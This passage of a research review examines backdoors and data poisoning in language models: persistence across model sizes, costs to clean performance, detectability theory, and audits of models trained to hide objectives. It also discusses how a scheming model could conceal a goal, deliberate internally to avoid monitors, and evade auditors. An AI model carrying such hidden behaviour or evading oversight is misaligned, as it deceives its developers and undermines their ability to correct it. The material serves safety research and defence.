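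Further training can also be too effective at removing a backdoor to reveal a difference between model sizes. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026), the researchers planted a backdoor during supervised fine-tuning, then trained the models on clean pairs of preferred and rejected answers. Afterward, responses to triggered and ordinary prompts received similar scores at all three sizes tested. Weaker or shorter training might have left some of the backdoor in place at one size but not another.

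### Backdoors from pretraining

Hu and colleagues provide the clearest case of a backdoor that appears more often in larger models after clean training. They pretrained three models on partly poisoned text, then gave them all the same clean post-training. This consisted of five passes over about 144,000 examples of instructions, tool use and safe answers, then preference training on 9,369 pairs of answers, and finally reinforcement learning on 200 command-line tasks.

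They used two kinds of trigger. One was a file path containing a certain word, which could occur naturally in a user's request. The other was a rare string of characters in a piece of text that accompanied an unrelated request. The table shows how often at least one of 32 attempts produced the hidden command, averaged over three training runs:

| Trigger | Model size | After supervised fine-tuning | After all post-training | Range of final rates |
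|---|---|---|---|---|
| File path | 0.6 billion | 14.2% | 13.1% | 0.5% to 30.6% |
| File path | 1.7 billion | 55.9% | 51.9% | 24.4% to 83.5% |
| File path | 4 billion | 92.0% | 92.7% | 87.9% to 96.7% |
| Rare string | 0.6 billion | 3.1% | 2.1% | 0.0% to 3.6% |
| Rare string | 1.7 billion | 6.8% | 4.0% | 0.3% to 9.4% |
| Rare string | 4 billion | 13.1% | 10.5% | 3.8% to 20.0% |

The averages rise with size for both triggers. For the file path, the final single-attempt success rate rose even more steeply, from 0.7% to 10.9% to 50.9% across the three sizes. But runs of the same size varied widely, and for the rare string the ranges for the three sizes are close or overlap. With a different style of poisoned document, the 4-billion-parameter model's final rate for the file-path trigger was only 3.2%, so the form of the poisoned text mattered at least as much as size.

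Most of the gap between sizes already existed after supervised fine-tuning. Through the later training stages, the file-path backdoor kept about 92% of its success rate in the smallest model, 93% in the middle one and all of it in the largest. These stages therefore give little evidence that size improves persistence. They may have been too mild, since the reinforcement learning used only 200 tasks, all unrelated to the trigger.

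Any large effect on persistence would have to come from supervised fine-tuning, but that stage also taught the models the chat format used in the tests, so the experiment can't isolate the effect. The rates straight after pretraining are also erratic. In the three 4-billion-parameter runs with the file-path trigger, they ranged from 1.3% to 85.0%, yet all three runs ended above 87%.

### Separating size from training text

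Size and saturation changed together in this experiment, since the smallest model had about 167 tokens per parameter, the middle one 59 and the largest 25. Marek and colleagues found that models closer to their storage limit forget more, so the smallest model could have lost its backdoor more easily even if size had no effect of its own. It is unclear how much this mattered, because their heavily trained model had seen about 100 times as many tokens per parameter as the smallest model here.

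Hu and colleagues also trained some models at a nearly constant ratio of about 25 tokens per parameter, though only once each. With 50,000 poisoned documents and the rare-string trigger, the final success rate no longer rose steadily with model size. It was 0.6% at 0.6 billion parameters, 20.8% at 1.7 billion and 0.8% at 4 billion.

These runs all used the same number of documents, so the documents' share of the text fell from 0.07% in the smallest model to 0.01% in the largest. If the share matters, the largest model was at a disadvantage. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* found that a fixed number was enough at every model size tested for a simpler behavior, but nobody has shown that this also holds for a hidden command.

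Results from the 1.7-billion-parameter model hint that saturation matters. In the main experiment, it was trained on 59 tokens per parameter, and none of its three runs ended above 9.4%. With 24 tokens per parameter and roughly a tenth as many poisoned documents, it reached 20.8%. Lower saturation would explain the difference, but so would an unusually successful run. The 0.6-billion-parameter model showed no such gain when its ratio fell from 167 to 25 tokens per parameter.

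A larger comparison, with a constant ratio of training tokens to parameters, is evidence against the claim. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) pretrained models at five sizes from 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters, with about 40 tokens per parameter. The poisoned text favored one of two competitors, such as Boeing over Airbus. The researchers then fine-tuned every model on the same clean chat and safety data, and measured how often each model gave a sentence praising the favored company a higher probability than the same sentence with the names swapped.

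Before fine-tuning, the bias was about equally strong in models of all sizes, especially with more poisoned text. This avoids one of the main problems in Hu and colleagues' work, where nobody could tell whether the larger models had initially learned the behavior more firmly. After fine-tuning, the smallest model kept about 40% of the bias, while the largest ones kept less than 15%. The larger models lost more even though they had seen far more pretraining text, which made the fixed amount of fine-tuning a smaller part of their total training.

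A likely reason is that the ability to learn from few examples also helps a model learn from later training, so if larger models pick up a hidden behavior faster, they may also pick up the developer's corrections faster. Which effect is stronger would depend on how closely the corrections relate to the behavior. The bias in this experiment had no trigger to hide it from later training, so it could appear whenever the two companies came up. It may also have depended on general habits of recommending and comparing things, which chat training changes.

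If the same bias appeared only after a trigger, it would receive weaker corrections, and the larger models might lose their disadvantage or even gain an advantage. Researchers could test this by repeating Graf and colleagues' experiment with a bias that appears only after a marker string. The design already keeps the ratio of text to parameters constant and starts the models from similar levels of bias. If the larger models kept more of the bias over several training runs, that would be much better evidence for an effect of size than any experiment so far.

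## What a hidden behavior does to normal performance

The cost of a hidden behavior to normal performance is the gap in clean performance between a model with the backdoor and an otherwise identical model without it. If *P* is a score on ordinary inputs, then

$$\text{cost} = P(\text{control}) - P(\text{backdoored})$$

where the control has the same design and size and went through the same training, but without the poisoned examples. A positive cost means that the backdoor made the model worse.

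### Why the control matters

When researchers add a backdoor by fine-tuning, they could simply compare the result with the model they started from. But that comparison adds two effects together:

$$P(\text{start}) - P(\text{backdoored}) = \big[P(\text{start}) - P(\text{control})\big] + \big[P(\text{control}) - P(\text{backdoored})\big]$$

The first bracket is the cost of the fine-tuning itself, which can be large. For *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 1,000 examples, 100 of which taught it to comply with harmful requests after a trigger. They fine-tuned another copy on 1,000 examples without any poison, then gave all three models 100 questions from each of four tests:

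| Test | Original model | Fine-tuned without poison | Fine-tuned with poison |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy (school science), correct | 95% | 50% | 75% |
| ARC-Challenge (harder science), correct | 84% | 41% | 54% |
| PIQA (everyday physical reasoning), correct | 76% | 58% | 69% |
| XSTest (harmless questions that look harmful), refused | 6% | 29% | 39% |

On the easier science questions, the backdoored model scored 20 points below the original model but 25 points above the control. Souly and colleagues attribute part of the general drop to format, because the fine-tuning data contained no multiple-choice questions and the models often explained an answer instead of giving its letter. They suggest that the backdoored model kept more of its ability because its training data were more varied. If so, even this control differed in more than the backdoor, since the poisoned examples made up a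 tenth of the data and whatever replaced them could also affect the scores. The backdoored model did worse than the control on XSTest, but a gap of ten refusals on 100 questions could be chance.

The same researchers' work on Pythia, with 6.9 billion parameters, is a closer match. They took a copy from step 142,000 of 143,000 in pretraining and trained it on five batches of poisoned text, then 995 ordinary batches. On eight benchmarks, its scores differed from the original model's by between −1.0 and +0.6 points, with an average difference of about 0.04 points. When they retested the original model, its score on one benchmark differed from the published figure by 1.5 points, so small differences in testing affected scores more than the backdoor did. However, the backdoor had already weakened during the 995 ordinary batches, so the result may understate the effect of a backdoor at full strength.

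### Poisoned and clean models at three sizes

Researchers need a matched control at every size to test whether a hidden behavior reduces normal performance less in larger models. Hu and colleagues had these controls, and after pretraining, their poisoned models' average score on five benchmarks was within one point of the control's at each size.

After post-training, the models received 300 requests to write a command for a computer's command line. The 4-billion-parameter models trained on the more effective style of poisoned document got the first token of the command right for 67.2% of requests and the whole command for 11.5%. The control scored 64.6% and 11.9%. Results at the two smaller sizes followed the same pattern.

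These gaps are too small to interpret. On 300 requests, the control's lead of 0.4 points is about one request. The poisoned models' lead of 2.6 points is about eight requests, and it doesn't show that the poison helped, because the sampling error of the control's score alone is 2.8 points.

The comparison after pretraining could also have missed a real drop in performance. At each size, the average for the poisoned models covers twelve runs, which combine two triggers, two styles of poisoned document and three random seeds. One style hardly ever produced a working backdoor. If only the three runs with the most effective trigger and style had lost a full point, the average would have fallen by a quarter of a point. All the models also scored close to chance on WinoGrande, a test of ambiguous pronouns and one of the five benchmarks, so their scores there had little room to fall.

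Because even the smallest model showed no visible drop in performance, it is also unclear how the loss changes with model size. The data would fit a loss that fell from 0.4 points to 0.1 as the models grew, stayed at 0.2, or rose from 0.1 to 0.4. Losses this small would be in line with the tiny ones estimated earlier from scaling laws.

### How small a loss an experiment can detect

When researchers find no visible cost, they have shown only that the cost is smaller than their experiment could detect. Suppose that a backdoored model and its control each answer *n* questions, chosen independently, and both get a share *p* right. Each score has a variance of *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*, and the variances add up, so the standard error of the difference is

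$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{2p(1-p)}{n}}$$

Researchers often treat a difference as real if it is at least two standard errors from zero. For a drop of half a point, or 0.005, to reach that threshold at a score of 58%, each model must answer

$$n = \frac{8p(1-p)}{0.005^2} = \frac{8 \times 0.58 \times 0.42}{0.000025} \approx 78{,}000$$

questions. Even then, the experiment would detect a true half-point drop only about half the time, since chance makes the measured drop too small as often as too large. For an 80% chance of detection, each model would have to answer about 153,000 questions. By the same formula, a test with 300 questions and scores near 65% can detect only gaps of about 8 points or more.

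Researchers need far fewer questions if both models answer the same ones, because a question that both get right or both get wrong adds no noise to the comparison. Let *b* be the share of questions that only the control gets right, and *c* the share that only the backdoored model gets right. The cost is *b* − *c*, and for a small cost the number of questions needed is about

$$n \approx \frac{4(b+c)}{0.005^2} = 160{,}000\,(b+c)$$

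If exactly one of the two models is right on 10% of the questions, 16,000 questions are enough, and if this happens on only 2%, 3,200 are enough. Pairing should therefore help most when comparing two fine-tuned versions of one model, because they will usually agree more often than two models pretrained from different random starting points.

A claim about model size requires even more data because it concerns the difference between two performance losses. To show that a half-point loss in a small model is absent in a large one, researchers have to test a backdoored model and a control at each size. If the questions are independent and scores are near 58%, each of the four models would have to answer about 156,000 questions.

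No number of questions can remove the variation between training runs. Two clean models trained with different random seeds will also get slightly different scores. If the standard deviation between runs is *σ*, and researchers train *k* backdoored models and *m* controls, this variation adds a standard error of

$$\sigma \sqrt{\frac{1}{k} + \frac{1}{m}}$$

With twelve poisoned runs and a single control, as in the pretraining comparison by Hu and colleagues, the standard error of the difference in mean performance is 1.04*σ*, where *σ* is the standard deviation between runs. If *σ* were half a point, the comparison could not reliably detect a loss of less than about one point at any one model size. With twelve controls, that limit would fall to about 0.4 points.

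The average loss per token is probably a more sensitive measure than benchmark scores, because every token of ordinary text reveals a small difference in the probabilities two models assign. Suppose the difference between the two models' losses on a token has a standard deviation of 0.3 nats. If tokens were independent, about 25 million of them would be enough to detect the increase of 1.2 × 10⁻⁴ nats estimated earlier for a 1-billion-parameter model. Developers can easily test a model on that much text, but they would still need enough control runs to show that the backdoor, not ordinary variation in training, caused the increase.

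### False alarms

A backdoor can also do harm by activating when its trigger is absent. If 0.06% of ordinary inputs set off the hidden behavior, accuracy falls by at most 0.06 percentage points, which is far too little to notice on a benchmark. But an assistant that answered a million such inputs a day would show the behavior in 600 responses to people who had not used the trigger, and some of them would probably report it. These false activations therefore affect whether the behavior stays hidden more than they affect how well the model works.

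Hu and colleagues found that, after post-training, none of the poisoned models produced the hidden command on 300 ordinary requests, with 32 attempts at each. If the true rate of false alarms is *q* and attempts are independent, the probability of seeing none in 9,600 attempts is (1 − *q*)⁹⁶⁰⁰. This probability falls to 5% when *q* is about 0.03%, so lower rates are hard to rule out. Repeated attempts at the same request are not really independent, so the actual upper limit is higher.

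The researchers also took the prompts designed for the rare-string trigger and removed the string or replaced it with a harmless identifier. The poisoned models then produced the command in at most 0.06% of attempts. The unpoisoned models never produced it, with or without a trigger. The 0.06% maximum covers all three model sizes together, so it doesn't show whether larger poisoned models produced the command less often when the trigger was absent.

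A harder test uses inputs that resemble the trigger. Souly and colleagues measured clean accuracy, the share of prompts without a trigger on which the model behaves normally, and near-trigger accuracy, the same share for prompts with a similar but incorrect trigger. The poisoned Llama model in the table above had a clean accuracy of 100% and a near-trigger accuracy of 93%, and it complied with 96% of harmful requests that included the real trigger. It had learned the backdoor well but did not always distinguish the real trigger from similar ones.

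In Pythia, poisoning left clean accuracy unchanged and lowered near-trigger accuracy somewhat. During further clean training, near-trigger accuracy quickly returned to almost 100%, while the attack success rate declined slowly. Clean training can therefore make a backdoor more precise before removing it, possibly because near-triggers resemble ordinary text more than the real trigger does, so the model learns to respond normally to them first. Souly and colleagues ran each of these tests at a single model size, so the results can't show whether these effects change with size.

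The informal Qwen2.5 experiment in *Sleeper Agents* compared models of different sizes. Half of its 100 test questions were about general knowledge, and the other half used words such as "deployment" or "activation", which resembled the trigger without matching it. False alarms mostly became rarer as the models grew, and the smallest model also responded less often to the real trigger. The post suggests that larger models are better at recognizing the exact trigger, though it mentions overfitting as another possible explanation.

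Fewer false alarms in larger models would fit the geometric argument that a wider network can separate the trigger from similar features more cleanly. But the smaller models may have learned less from their single pass over 1,000 examples, in which case more training would close the gap. With only 100 questions, a single false alarm also changes the measured rate by one percentage point. A better experiment would train models of every size to the same attack success rate, then compare their false alarms on several thousand near-triggers.

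### Backdoors that testing cannot find

Experiments can only set an upper limit on how much normal performance a model loses by carrying a hidden behavior, while theory can show how small that loss could be in principle. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) studies two-class classifiers whose dishonest trainer keeps a secret key. Anyone with the key can reverse the classifier's answer by changing the input very slightly.

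Their first main theorem assumes that one-way functions exist. These functions are easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse, and much of modern cryptography depends on their existence. Under this assumption, for every training procedure there is a backdoor that no efficient test can find by giving the model inputs and looking at its answers. A test is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some polynomial in *n*, a number that sets how hard the secret is to break. Even a tester who could query both the original classifier and the backdoored one could not feasibly find an input on which they differ.

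The two classifiers must therefore be almost equally accurate. Suppose they disagreed on a share *ε* of ordinary inputs. A tester who compared their answers on randomly drawn inputs would find a disagreement after about 1/*ε* attempts. Because no efficient tester can find one, *ε* must eventually become smaller than one divided by any polynomial in *n*. The accuracies can't differ by more than *ε*, so the hidden behavior reduces accuracy on ordinary inputs by a negligible amount at most.

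Another theorem in the paper covers testers who can also read all the model's parameters and its training data. Here the guarantee applies to random Fourier features, a learning method that trains only the output weights of a network with one hidden layer and leaves the hidden layer's weights random. The proof assumes that certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions, cannot be solved efficiently. Goldwasser and colleagues prove a similar result for another type of simple network, but leave open whether other popular training methods allow such backdoors.

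These results show that a backdoor does not have to reduce clean performance. They don't show that ordinary training on poisoned examples would produce such a backdoor, since the dishonest trainer in the proofs designs it deliberately. They also give little support to the claim that larger models lose less clean performance, because the guarantee does not require a large host model. Size helps only with the parameters and computation that the first type of backdoor adds, which Goldwasser and colleagues note could be small relative to a large network.

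### Detection and the capacity of the function class

The testers in those theorems have to judge a model without knowing what a triggered input looks like. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, studied an easier task, in which a defender sees a particular input and has to decide whether it is a trigger. They describe the task as a game:

1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and an original function *f* from a class *F* of functions that answer 0 or 1.
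2. Chance selects the trigger *x\** from that distribution.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function *f\** from the same class. It must give a different answer from *f* on the trigger, but may differ from *f* on at most a share *ε* of inputs.
4. The defender receives either *f* with a random input or *f\** with the trigger, each with a probability of one half, and has to tell which.

If the original function is always correct, *ε* is the most accuracy that the backdoor can cost.

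The result depends on the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension of the class, which is a measure of its flexibility. It is the largest number *d* of inputs for which the class contains a function for every possible combination of answers. For a defender with unlimited computing power, the highest achievable probability of winning is

$$\max\left(\tfrac{1}{2},\; 1 - \Theta(d\,\varepsilon)\right)$$

where Θ means "up to a constant factor" and *d* is large. The defender can be almost certain of winning only if *ε* is much smaller than 1/*d*.

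Surprisingly, a backdoor that changes *fewer* ordinary answers is easier to detect in this game, because the defender can take a larger sample before it is likely to include a changed answer. The defender uses a sample of the received function's answers to predict a normal function's answer on the suspicious input, repeats this with fresh samples, and checks whether the majority prediction matches the received function's answer. To learn a function from a class with VC dimension *d*, the defender needs considerably more than *d* inputs in each sample, but with more than about 1/*ε* inputs, the sample will probably include some whose answers the attacker changed. Both conditions can hold only if *d* is well below 1/*ε*.

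An attacker has to change the answers to roughly one in *d* ordinary inputs to escape this defender. If the constant factor were 1, that would be one in a million for a class with a VC dimension of a million. Larger networks of a given design generally have a higher VC dimension, so the theorem gives some support to the idea that larger models can hide a backdoor with less damage to clean performance.

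The number of bits in a model's parameters also limits its VC dimension. A class that can produce every combination of answers on *d* inputs must contain at least 2ᵈ functions. A model whose parameters take up *R* bits can represent at most 2ᴿ functions, so *d* cannot exceed *R*.

The theorem is still far from a prediction about language models. It concerns the hardest case in a class of functions, and training may reach only a small part of that class. It also requires a backdoor method that works for a randomly chosen trigger. If attackers could choose the trigger, they could easily make the backdoor undetectable.

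Computing time is another obstacle, since the strategy in the proof takes exponentially long. Christiano and colleagues show that no efficient defender can succeed for some classes, including Boolean circuits, which are networks of simple logic gates, when the number of gates grows polynomially with the input length *n*. Their proof assumes that one-way functions exist and that programs can be scrambled so thoroughly that nobody can efficiently tell which of two equivalent programs a scrambled version came from. Under these assumptions, no efficient defender can do noticeably better than guessing, even if the backdoor changes the answer to just one of the 2ⁿ possible inputs.

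Decision trees, which reach an answer through a series of yes-or-no checks, are much easier to defend. If all inputs are equally likely and the tree's size grows only polynomially with *n*, the defender can detect a trigger in about the time it takes to run the tree once, because the trigger tends to lead down an unusually long path. Large trees and large circuits both have a high VC dimension, a measure of capacity, so for a defender with limited computing power, the difficulty of finding a backdoor depends on both the model's capacity and how easily the defender can follow its computation.

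## From fixed triggers to divergent objectives

Researchers planted nearly all the hidden behaviors described so far, and most of these behaviors pair one cue with one response. A divergent objective asks much more of a model. Suppose a company's coding assistant has the hidden goal of making the company depend on it. To pursue that goal without anyone noticing, the assistant has to:

- represent the goal in a form that affects its choices
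- recognize when acting on the goal would pay, for example when nobody will review a change to the code
- work out what serves the goal in that situation, such as writing code that only it can easily maintain
- do its assigned work as well as an assistant without the goal would

A fixed response needs far less. Hu and colleagues, whose backdoor always produced the same command, note that they have not shown whether a model would keep a backdoor equally well if it had to tailor the command to the computer it was working on, or if the trigger depended on a combination of facts. They are particularly concerned about coding agents that could add a different vulnerability to each program they edit. The insecure-code backdoor of Bowen and colleagues is closer to this case because the model has to write new code each time, but their evidence of a size effect was weakest for this behavior.

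### When only the goal has to be added

The best argument that capability reduces the extra storage a hidden objective needs is that a capable model already has most of the required skills. A model that can run a long software project must be able to plan, predict what a reviewer will object to, and tell a test environment from a live system. It uses these skills routinely, so it could also use them to pursue a hidden goal without extra storage.

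Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, examined a demanding version of this case. A schemer, in his terms, is a model that performs well in training because this will help it gain power later, which it can then use for goals that extend beyond the training task. Carlsmith, in *Simplicity arguments for scheming*, a section of the same work, estimates how many parameters such a goal would take. Suppose a model with a trillion parameters uses at most 1% of them for concepts as complex as honesty, and knows at least 10,000 such concepts. Then each concept takes at most

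$$\frac{0.01 \times 10^{12}}{10^4} = 10^6$$

parameters, or a millionth of the model. Even this overstates what a goal would add, because any capable model needs the concept of honesty anyway, whether or not honesty is its goal. The added cost is only that of "pointing" at a concept the model already has. If the model had 2⁵⁰ concepts that could serve as goals, a label of 50 bits would be enough to pick out any one of them. At one bit per parameter, that is 50 parameters, a twenty-billionth of the model.

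By this estimate, a goal could take up less storage than the random 100-token phrase, which needs 1,700 bits. But 50 parameters are negligible even in a model with 600 million, so a larger model gains nothing from having more room. Its advantage is that it already has the concepts and planning skills. A model without them would have to learn them before it could pursue the goal, which would take far more than 50 bits. The extra storage an objective requires may therefore drop sharply once a model is capable enough, then hardly change as the model gets larger.

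The weak point in the 50-bit estimate is the idea of a pointer, which assumes that a network has something like a slot where training can write a goal, and that the rest of the network will then pursue whatever goal the slot contains. Carlsmith doubts that anyone should rely on this assumption. If a model's goals are instead spread over thousands of habits and preferences, giving it a new goal would mean changing many of them, and 50 bits would be far too low.

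A pointer to the developer's intended goal would take just as little storage, so low storage requirements alone don't favor divergent goals. The simplicity argument for scheming is that almost any long-term goal could motivate a schemer, so training could settle on whichever is easiest to encode, while an aligned model needs one particular goal. Carlsmith illustrates this with an imaginary numbered list of concepts. If the intended goal is number 12,634, writing its number takes 14 bits, whereas if one of the first 100 concepts would do for a schemer, writing its number takes at most 7. The schemer's goal therefore needs at least 7 fewer bits, a minute advantage in a model that stores trillions of bits.

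### Time spent on a hidden goal

Pursuing an objective also takes computation each time the model considers whether to act on it. If the model writes 20 extra tokens of deliberation, they add 10% to a 200-token answer but only 0.1% to a 20,000-token task. More generally, if the model deliberates *n* times during a task of *T* tokens and uses *c* tokens each time, the added share is

$$\text{overhead} = \frac{n\,c}{T}$$

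Long tasks reduce the overhead of a hidden goal only if the model doesn't check too often for opportunities to act on it. If it checks every 200 tokens, a 20,000-token task includes 100 checks, and the overhead is back to 10%.

Model size does not appear in this formula. A larger model uses more computation per token, but the increase applies equally to the deliberation and the assigned work. Size could still matter indirectly, because people give longer tasks to more capable models, and a more capable model may need fewer tokens to reach the same judgment.

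Carlsmith distinguishes between the decision to perform well in training, which a model could make once and store, and the search for an opportunity to act, which it may have to repeat. If the model stores the decision, training could strengthen the conclusion "do well" and then eliminate the hidden goal that led to it, since only the conclusion improves the model's results.

A monitor can also read written deliberation. A model could avoid this by deliberating inside its layers, but it can perform only a limited number of computations there one after another. Carlsmith considers a network with 1,000 layers that performs fewer than 10,000 such steps per input. If the network must spend ten steps deciding to perform well before it can start the task, the decision uses about 0.1% of those steps. Encoding a simpler goal saves at most 0.0001% of the parameters, even if each concept takes a million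 parameters, which is a generous estimate. Carlsmith concludes that the lost time probably matters more to a schemer than the saved storage.

He calls this calculation "very initial and hazy". A percentage of computation is not directly comparable to a percentage of parameters, and a model might reason about its hidden goal in parallel with the task, which would take no extra steps. The calculation is still useful because it identifies the computation spent reasoning about a hidden goal, which planted triggers barely require.

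The amount of reasoning an objective requires also depends on the people watching the model. Carlsmith thinks a sophisticated model could easily work out that good behavior in training serves its long-term goals, but would find it harder to tell whether an opportunity to act on those goals was real if developers regularly set traps. He compares the model to a person planning a theft in a surveillance state, where the police stage fake opportunities and control much of what the person hears. The model could wait for an unmistakable opportunity, but in the meantime it would do honest work, including work that helps its developers find hidden goals. If it sabotaged that work, it would have to explain each suspicious action and keep its explanations consistent under scrutiny.

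For this reason, greater capability doesn't automatically make hiding easier. If a model improves while its monitors stay the same, deceiving them should take less effort, but it may not if developers use equally improved models as monitors.

### How hard training pushes against small costs

Training can eliminate a wasteful habit only if it is sensitive enough to the waste. Carlsmith uses the word "slack" for the room that training leaves for such inefficiencies. A simple calculation shows how this depends on cost. Suppose a model deliberates about its hidden goal on a share *p* of tasks, where *p* = 1/(1 + *e*^−θ) and θ is a parameter that training can adjust. If each deliberation lowers the reward by *c*, the average reward is *R*₀ − *cp*. One training step with learning rate *η* then changes θ by

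$$\Delta\theta = -\eta\, c\, p\,(1-p)$$

If the loss of reward is proportional to the extra tokens, cutting the overhead from 10% to 0.1% makes this correction 100 times slower. The correction is also slow if the model almost always deliberates. At *p* = 0.99, it is about 25 times weaker than at *p* = 0.5, because training rarely samples episodes in which the model skips the deliberation. A consistent habit that adds few tokens could therefore outlast training, although even weak pressure adds up if training continues for long enough.

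Developers can increase the pressure. Carlsmith mentions setting stricter time limits, allowing less computation and requiring models to plan in text that people can read. These measures can also make the model worse at legitimate work, which limits how far developers will take them.

Carlsmith illustrates another possible disadvantage by comparing two people who stack bricks for a million years. One loves stacking bricks, and the other does it only for a payment at the end. Even if both are equally intelligent, the first may develop better habits and a better eye for the work. Similarly, a model whose skills all serve its assigned task might outperform one that has to derive each good action from a distant goal. Carlsmith calls the argument speculative and gives it little weight, since people with purely practical motives often work very well.

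### Whether such a goal would arise on its own

A researcher who plants a backdoor supplies examples that reward it. Nobody supplies such examples for an unintended goal, so it has to arise from training on something else. If such a goal needed little storage and computation, a model could carry it, but that would not cause training to produce it.

One argument that training might produce a scheming model anyway relies on counting. *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) describes the general pattern, in which a draw from a space will probably be an X if the space contains many more Xs than Ys and there is no strong reason to expect a Y. Many different goals could lead a model to scheme and still do well in training, while relatively few are the intended ones. On this view, training is likely to produce a schemer.

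Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, reply that the same reasoning would imply that neural networks can't generalize. They cite a network trained on 992 addition problems with four-digit numbers. There are 100 million possible problems, and almost every function that gives the right answers to the 992 gives wrong answers to nearly all the rest. Yet networks trained this way solve problems they have not seen. Other researchers have rewarded failure on a separate set of examples to produce networks that fit their training data but fail elsewhere. Many of these networks are close in parameter space to networks that generalize, but ordinary training doesn't produce them.

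This is a serious objection to any claim that a network's spare capacity will fill with unwanted goals. Belrose and Pope point out that wider networks can represent more bad functions than narrow ones, but usually generalize better and never worse, provided researchers adjust the training settings to the width. Planted backdoors, like the networks rewarded for failing, show that a network can contain the behavior and that training will produce it when the data require it, but not how often training produces it otherwise.

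Critics in the essay's comments replied that the argument should not count all functions equally. Simpler functions correspond to more parameter settings, so a count weighted accordingly predicts that networks will generalize, but may still favor unintended goals. One commenter added that scheming differs from ordinary failure to generalize. A schemer gives the right answers in training because of its goal, whatever that goal is, so correct answers are no evidence against scheming.

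That reply is convincing for a model already capable of scheming, but it doesn't explain how the model came to have the goal. Carlsmith finds a looser version of the counting argument somewhat persuasive, mainly as a reason not to dismiss the possibility. Belrose and Pope put the chance that scheming emerges spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less. Their objection to the counting argument can't support such a low number by itself, because rejecting an argument for scheming doesn't provide evidence against it.

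Belrose and Pope do offer some evidence of that second kind. Networks tend to learn functions whose output changes little when the input changes little, while a schemer has to change its behavior dramatically in response to subtle signs of an opportunity. Backdoors show that training can overcome this tendency, in some cases with 250 documents. But those documents contained the trigger and the unwanted response, and training would include no such examples for a goal that nobody planted. Belrose and Pope also argue that long chains of reasoning would be hard to fit into a network that behaves like a collection of shallower ones. This matters less for models that reason in writing, because the network runs again for each new token.

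In the same essay, Belrose and Pope treat an AI's goal as a description of its behavior, which comes from many habits that different situations activate. They also argue that keeping goals separate from the machinery that pursues them is inefficient, because the network must retain information that its current goal doesn't need. General-purpose assistants have to do this to some extent anyway, since users keep giving them new tasks. But following instructions for many short-term tasks is different from having a lasting goal of one's own. If Belrose and Pope are right about goals, a divergent objective is a large collection of altered habits, and some of those habits would probably show in ordinary work.

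Unintended goals do appear in simple systems. A commenter on the essay describes an experiment by Langosco and colleagues, who trained a game-playing program to collect a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level. The program learned to go right instead. When the researchers moved the coin in a couple of percent of the training games, the program learned to go for the coin. Nobody had planted the wrong goal, but it was easy to expose and correct, and the program had no understanding of its training that would have let it hide it.

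### Models trained to have hidden objectives

Some model organisms come closer to having divergent objectives than any that respond to a marker string. For *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit errors in the system that scored its answers, and to conceal this objective. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the teams found it. Since the exercise used a single model organism, it can't show whether size makes an objective easier to hide.

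Sheshadri and colleagues extended the approach to 56 versions of Llama-3.3-70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviors. Some behaviors are closer to habits than goals, such as growing more cheerful as a conversation goes on. Others are closer to objectives. One group of models favors Russia's interests in policy discussions, another tries to make users emotionally attached to it, and a third inserts messages about AI welfare into its output, but only when it takes that output to be training data for other models.

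The researchers trained half of the models on 3,000 conversations that demonstrated the behavior, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. They trained the other half on 40,000 invented documents, such as reports in which evaluators described the behavior. The second method partly tests the idea that a capable model needs only the goal. These models read about what an assistant called PRISM-4 does, and they did it when a prompt told them that they were PRISM-4, so they must have used existing skills to turn the descriptions into actions. But the documents described specific examples of each behavior, so the models didn't have to work out everything from a bare goal.

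All the models trained on documents frequently disclosed their hidden behavior until the researchers trained them not to. One method trained the models on conversations with the disclosures edited out, and the other also penalized the original disclosures. Adding the penalty worked better. Models that had learned the behavior from demonstrations disclosed it less often than models that had learned it from documents. A goal that a model can describe to itself may be efficient to store, but it also seems to be easier to elicit.

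The researchers then had an AI agent, based on Claude Haiku 4.5, interview each model 16 times with each set of auditing tools. At the end of an interview, the agent made ten guesses, and a single correct one counted as success. With ordinary chat alone it succeeded in 35.5% of interviews. Some extra tools helped and others did harm:

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| the model continues many varied pieces of plain text | 58.0% |
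| the model writes many messages as if it were the user | 53.2% |
| the model continues many responses whose first words another model has chosen | 51.6% |
| the agent sees summaries of an automated safety test | 30.9% |
| a change to the model's activations that should make it more honest | 22.3% |

Training mattered as much as tools. Averaged over the tools, success was 51.3% for models that had learned from documents and from edited conversations, but 22.2% for those that had learned from demonstrations and then received penalties for confessing. These figures probably overstate what an auditor could do with an unknown model, because the agent knew that there was a behavior to find and could make ten guesses. But the agent had only 25,000 tokens per interview, and a stronger auditor might find more.

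The audits also support the idea that a goal is detectable if it affects ordinary work. Through chat alone, the agent reliably found flattery, self-promotion and attempts at emotional bonding, all of which appear in everyday answers. It rarely found a behavior that the models showed only to researchers from Anthropic, which was to give them nothing but positive feedback, because this condition was hard to meet by chance. When the agent could sample messages that the models wrote as a user, many of the invented users claimed to work at Anthropic. With that clue to the condition, the agent identified the behavior in 15 of 16 interviews with one model and 14 of 16 with another.

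AuditBench provides only limited evidence about clean performance. Sheshadri and colleagues tested three models on four measures of instruction following and found that the models retained an average of 95.4% of the original model's performance. If the original scored 80%, this would be a loss of about 3.7 points, whereas Hu and colleagues found no measurable loss. The three models also invented facts about themselves and sometimes wandered off topic, which the researchers regard as normal side effects of narrow fine-tuning. Sheshadri and colleagues compared the models with the original before fine-tuning, but not with a control fine-tuned on similar data without the hidden behavior, so the loss could come from the hidden behavior, the training against confessions, or fine-tuning in general.

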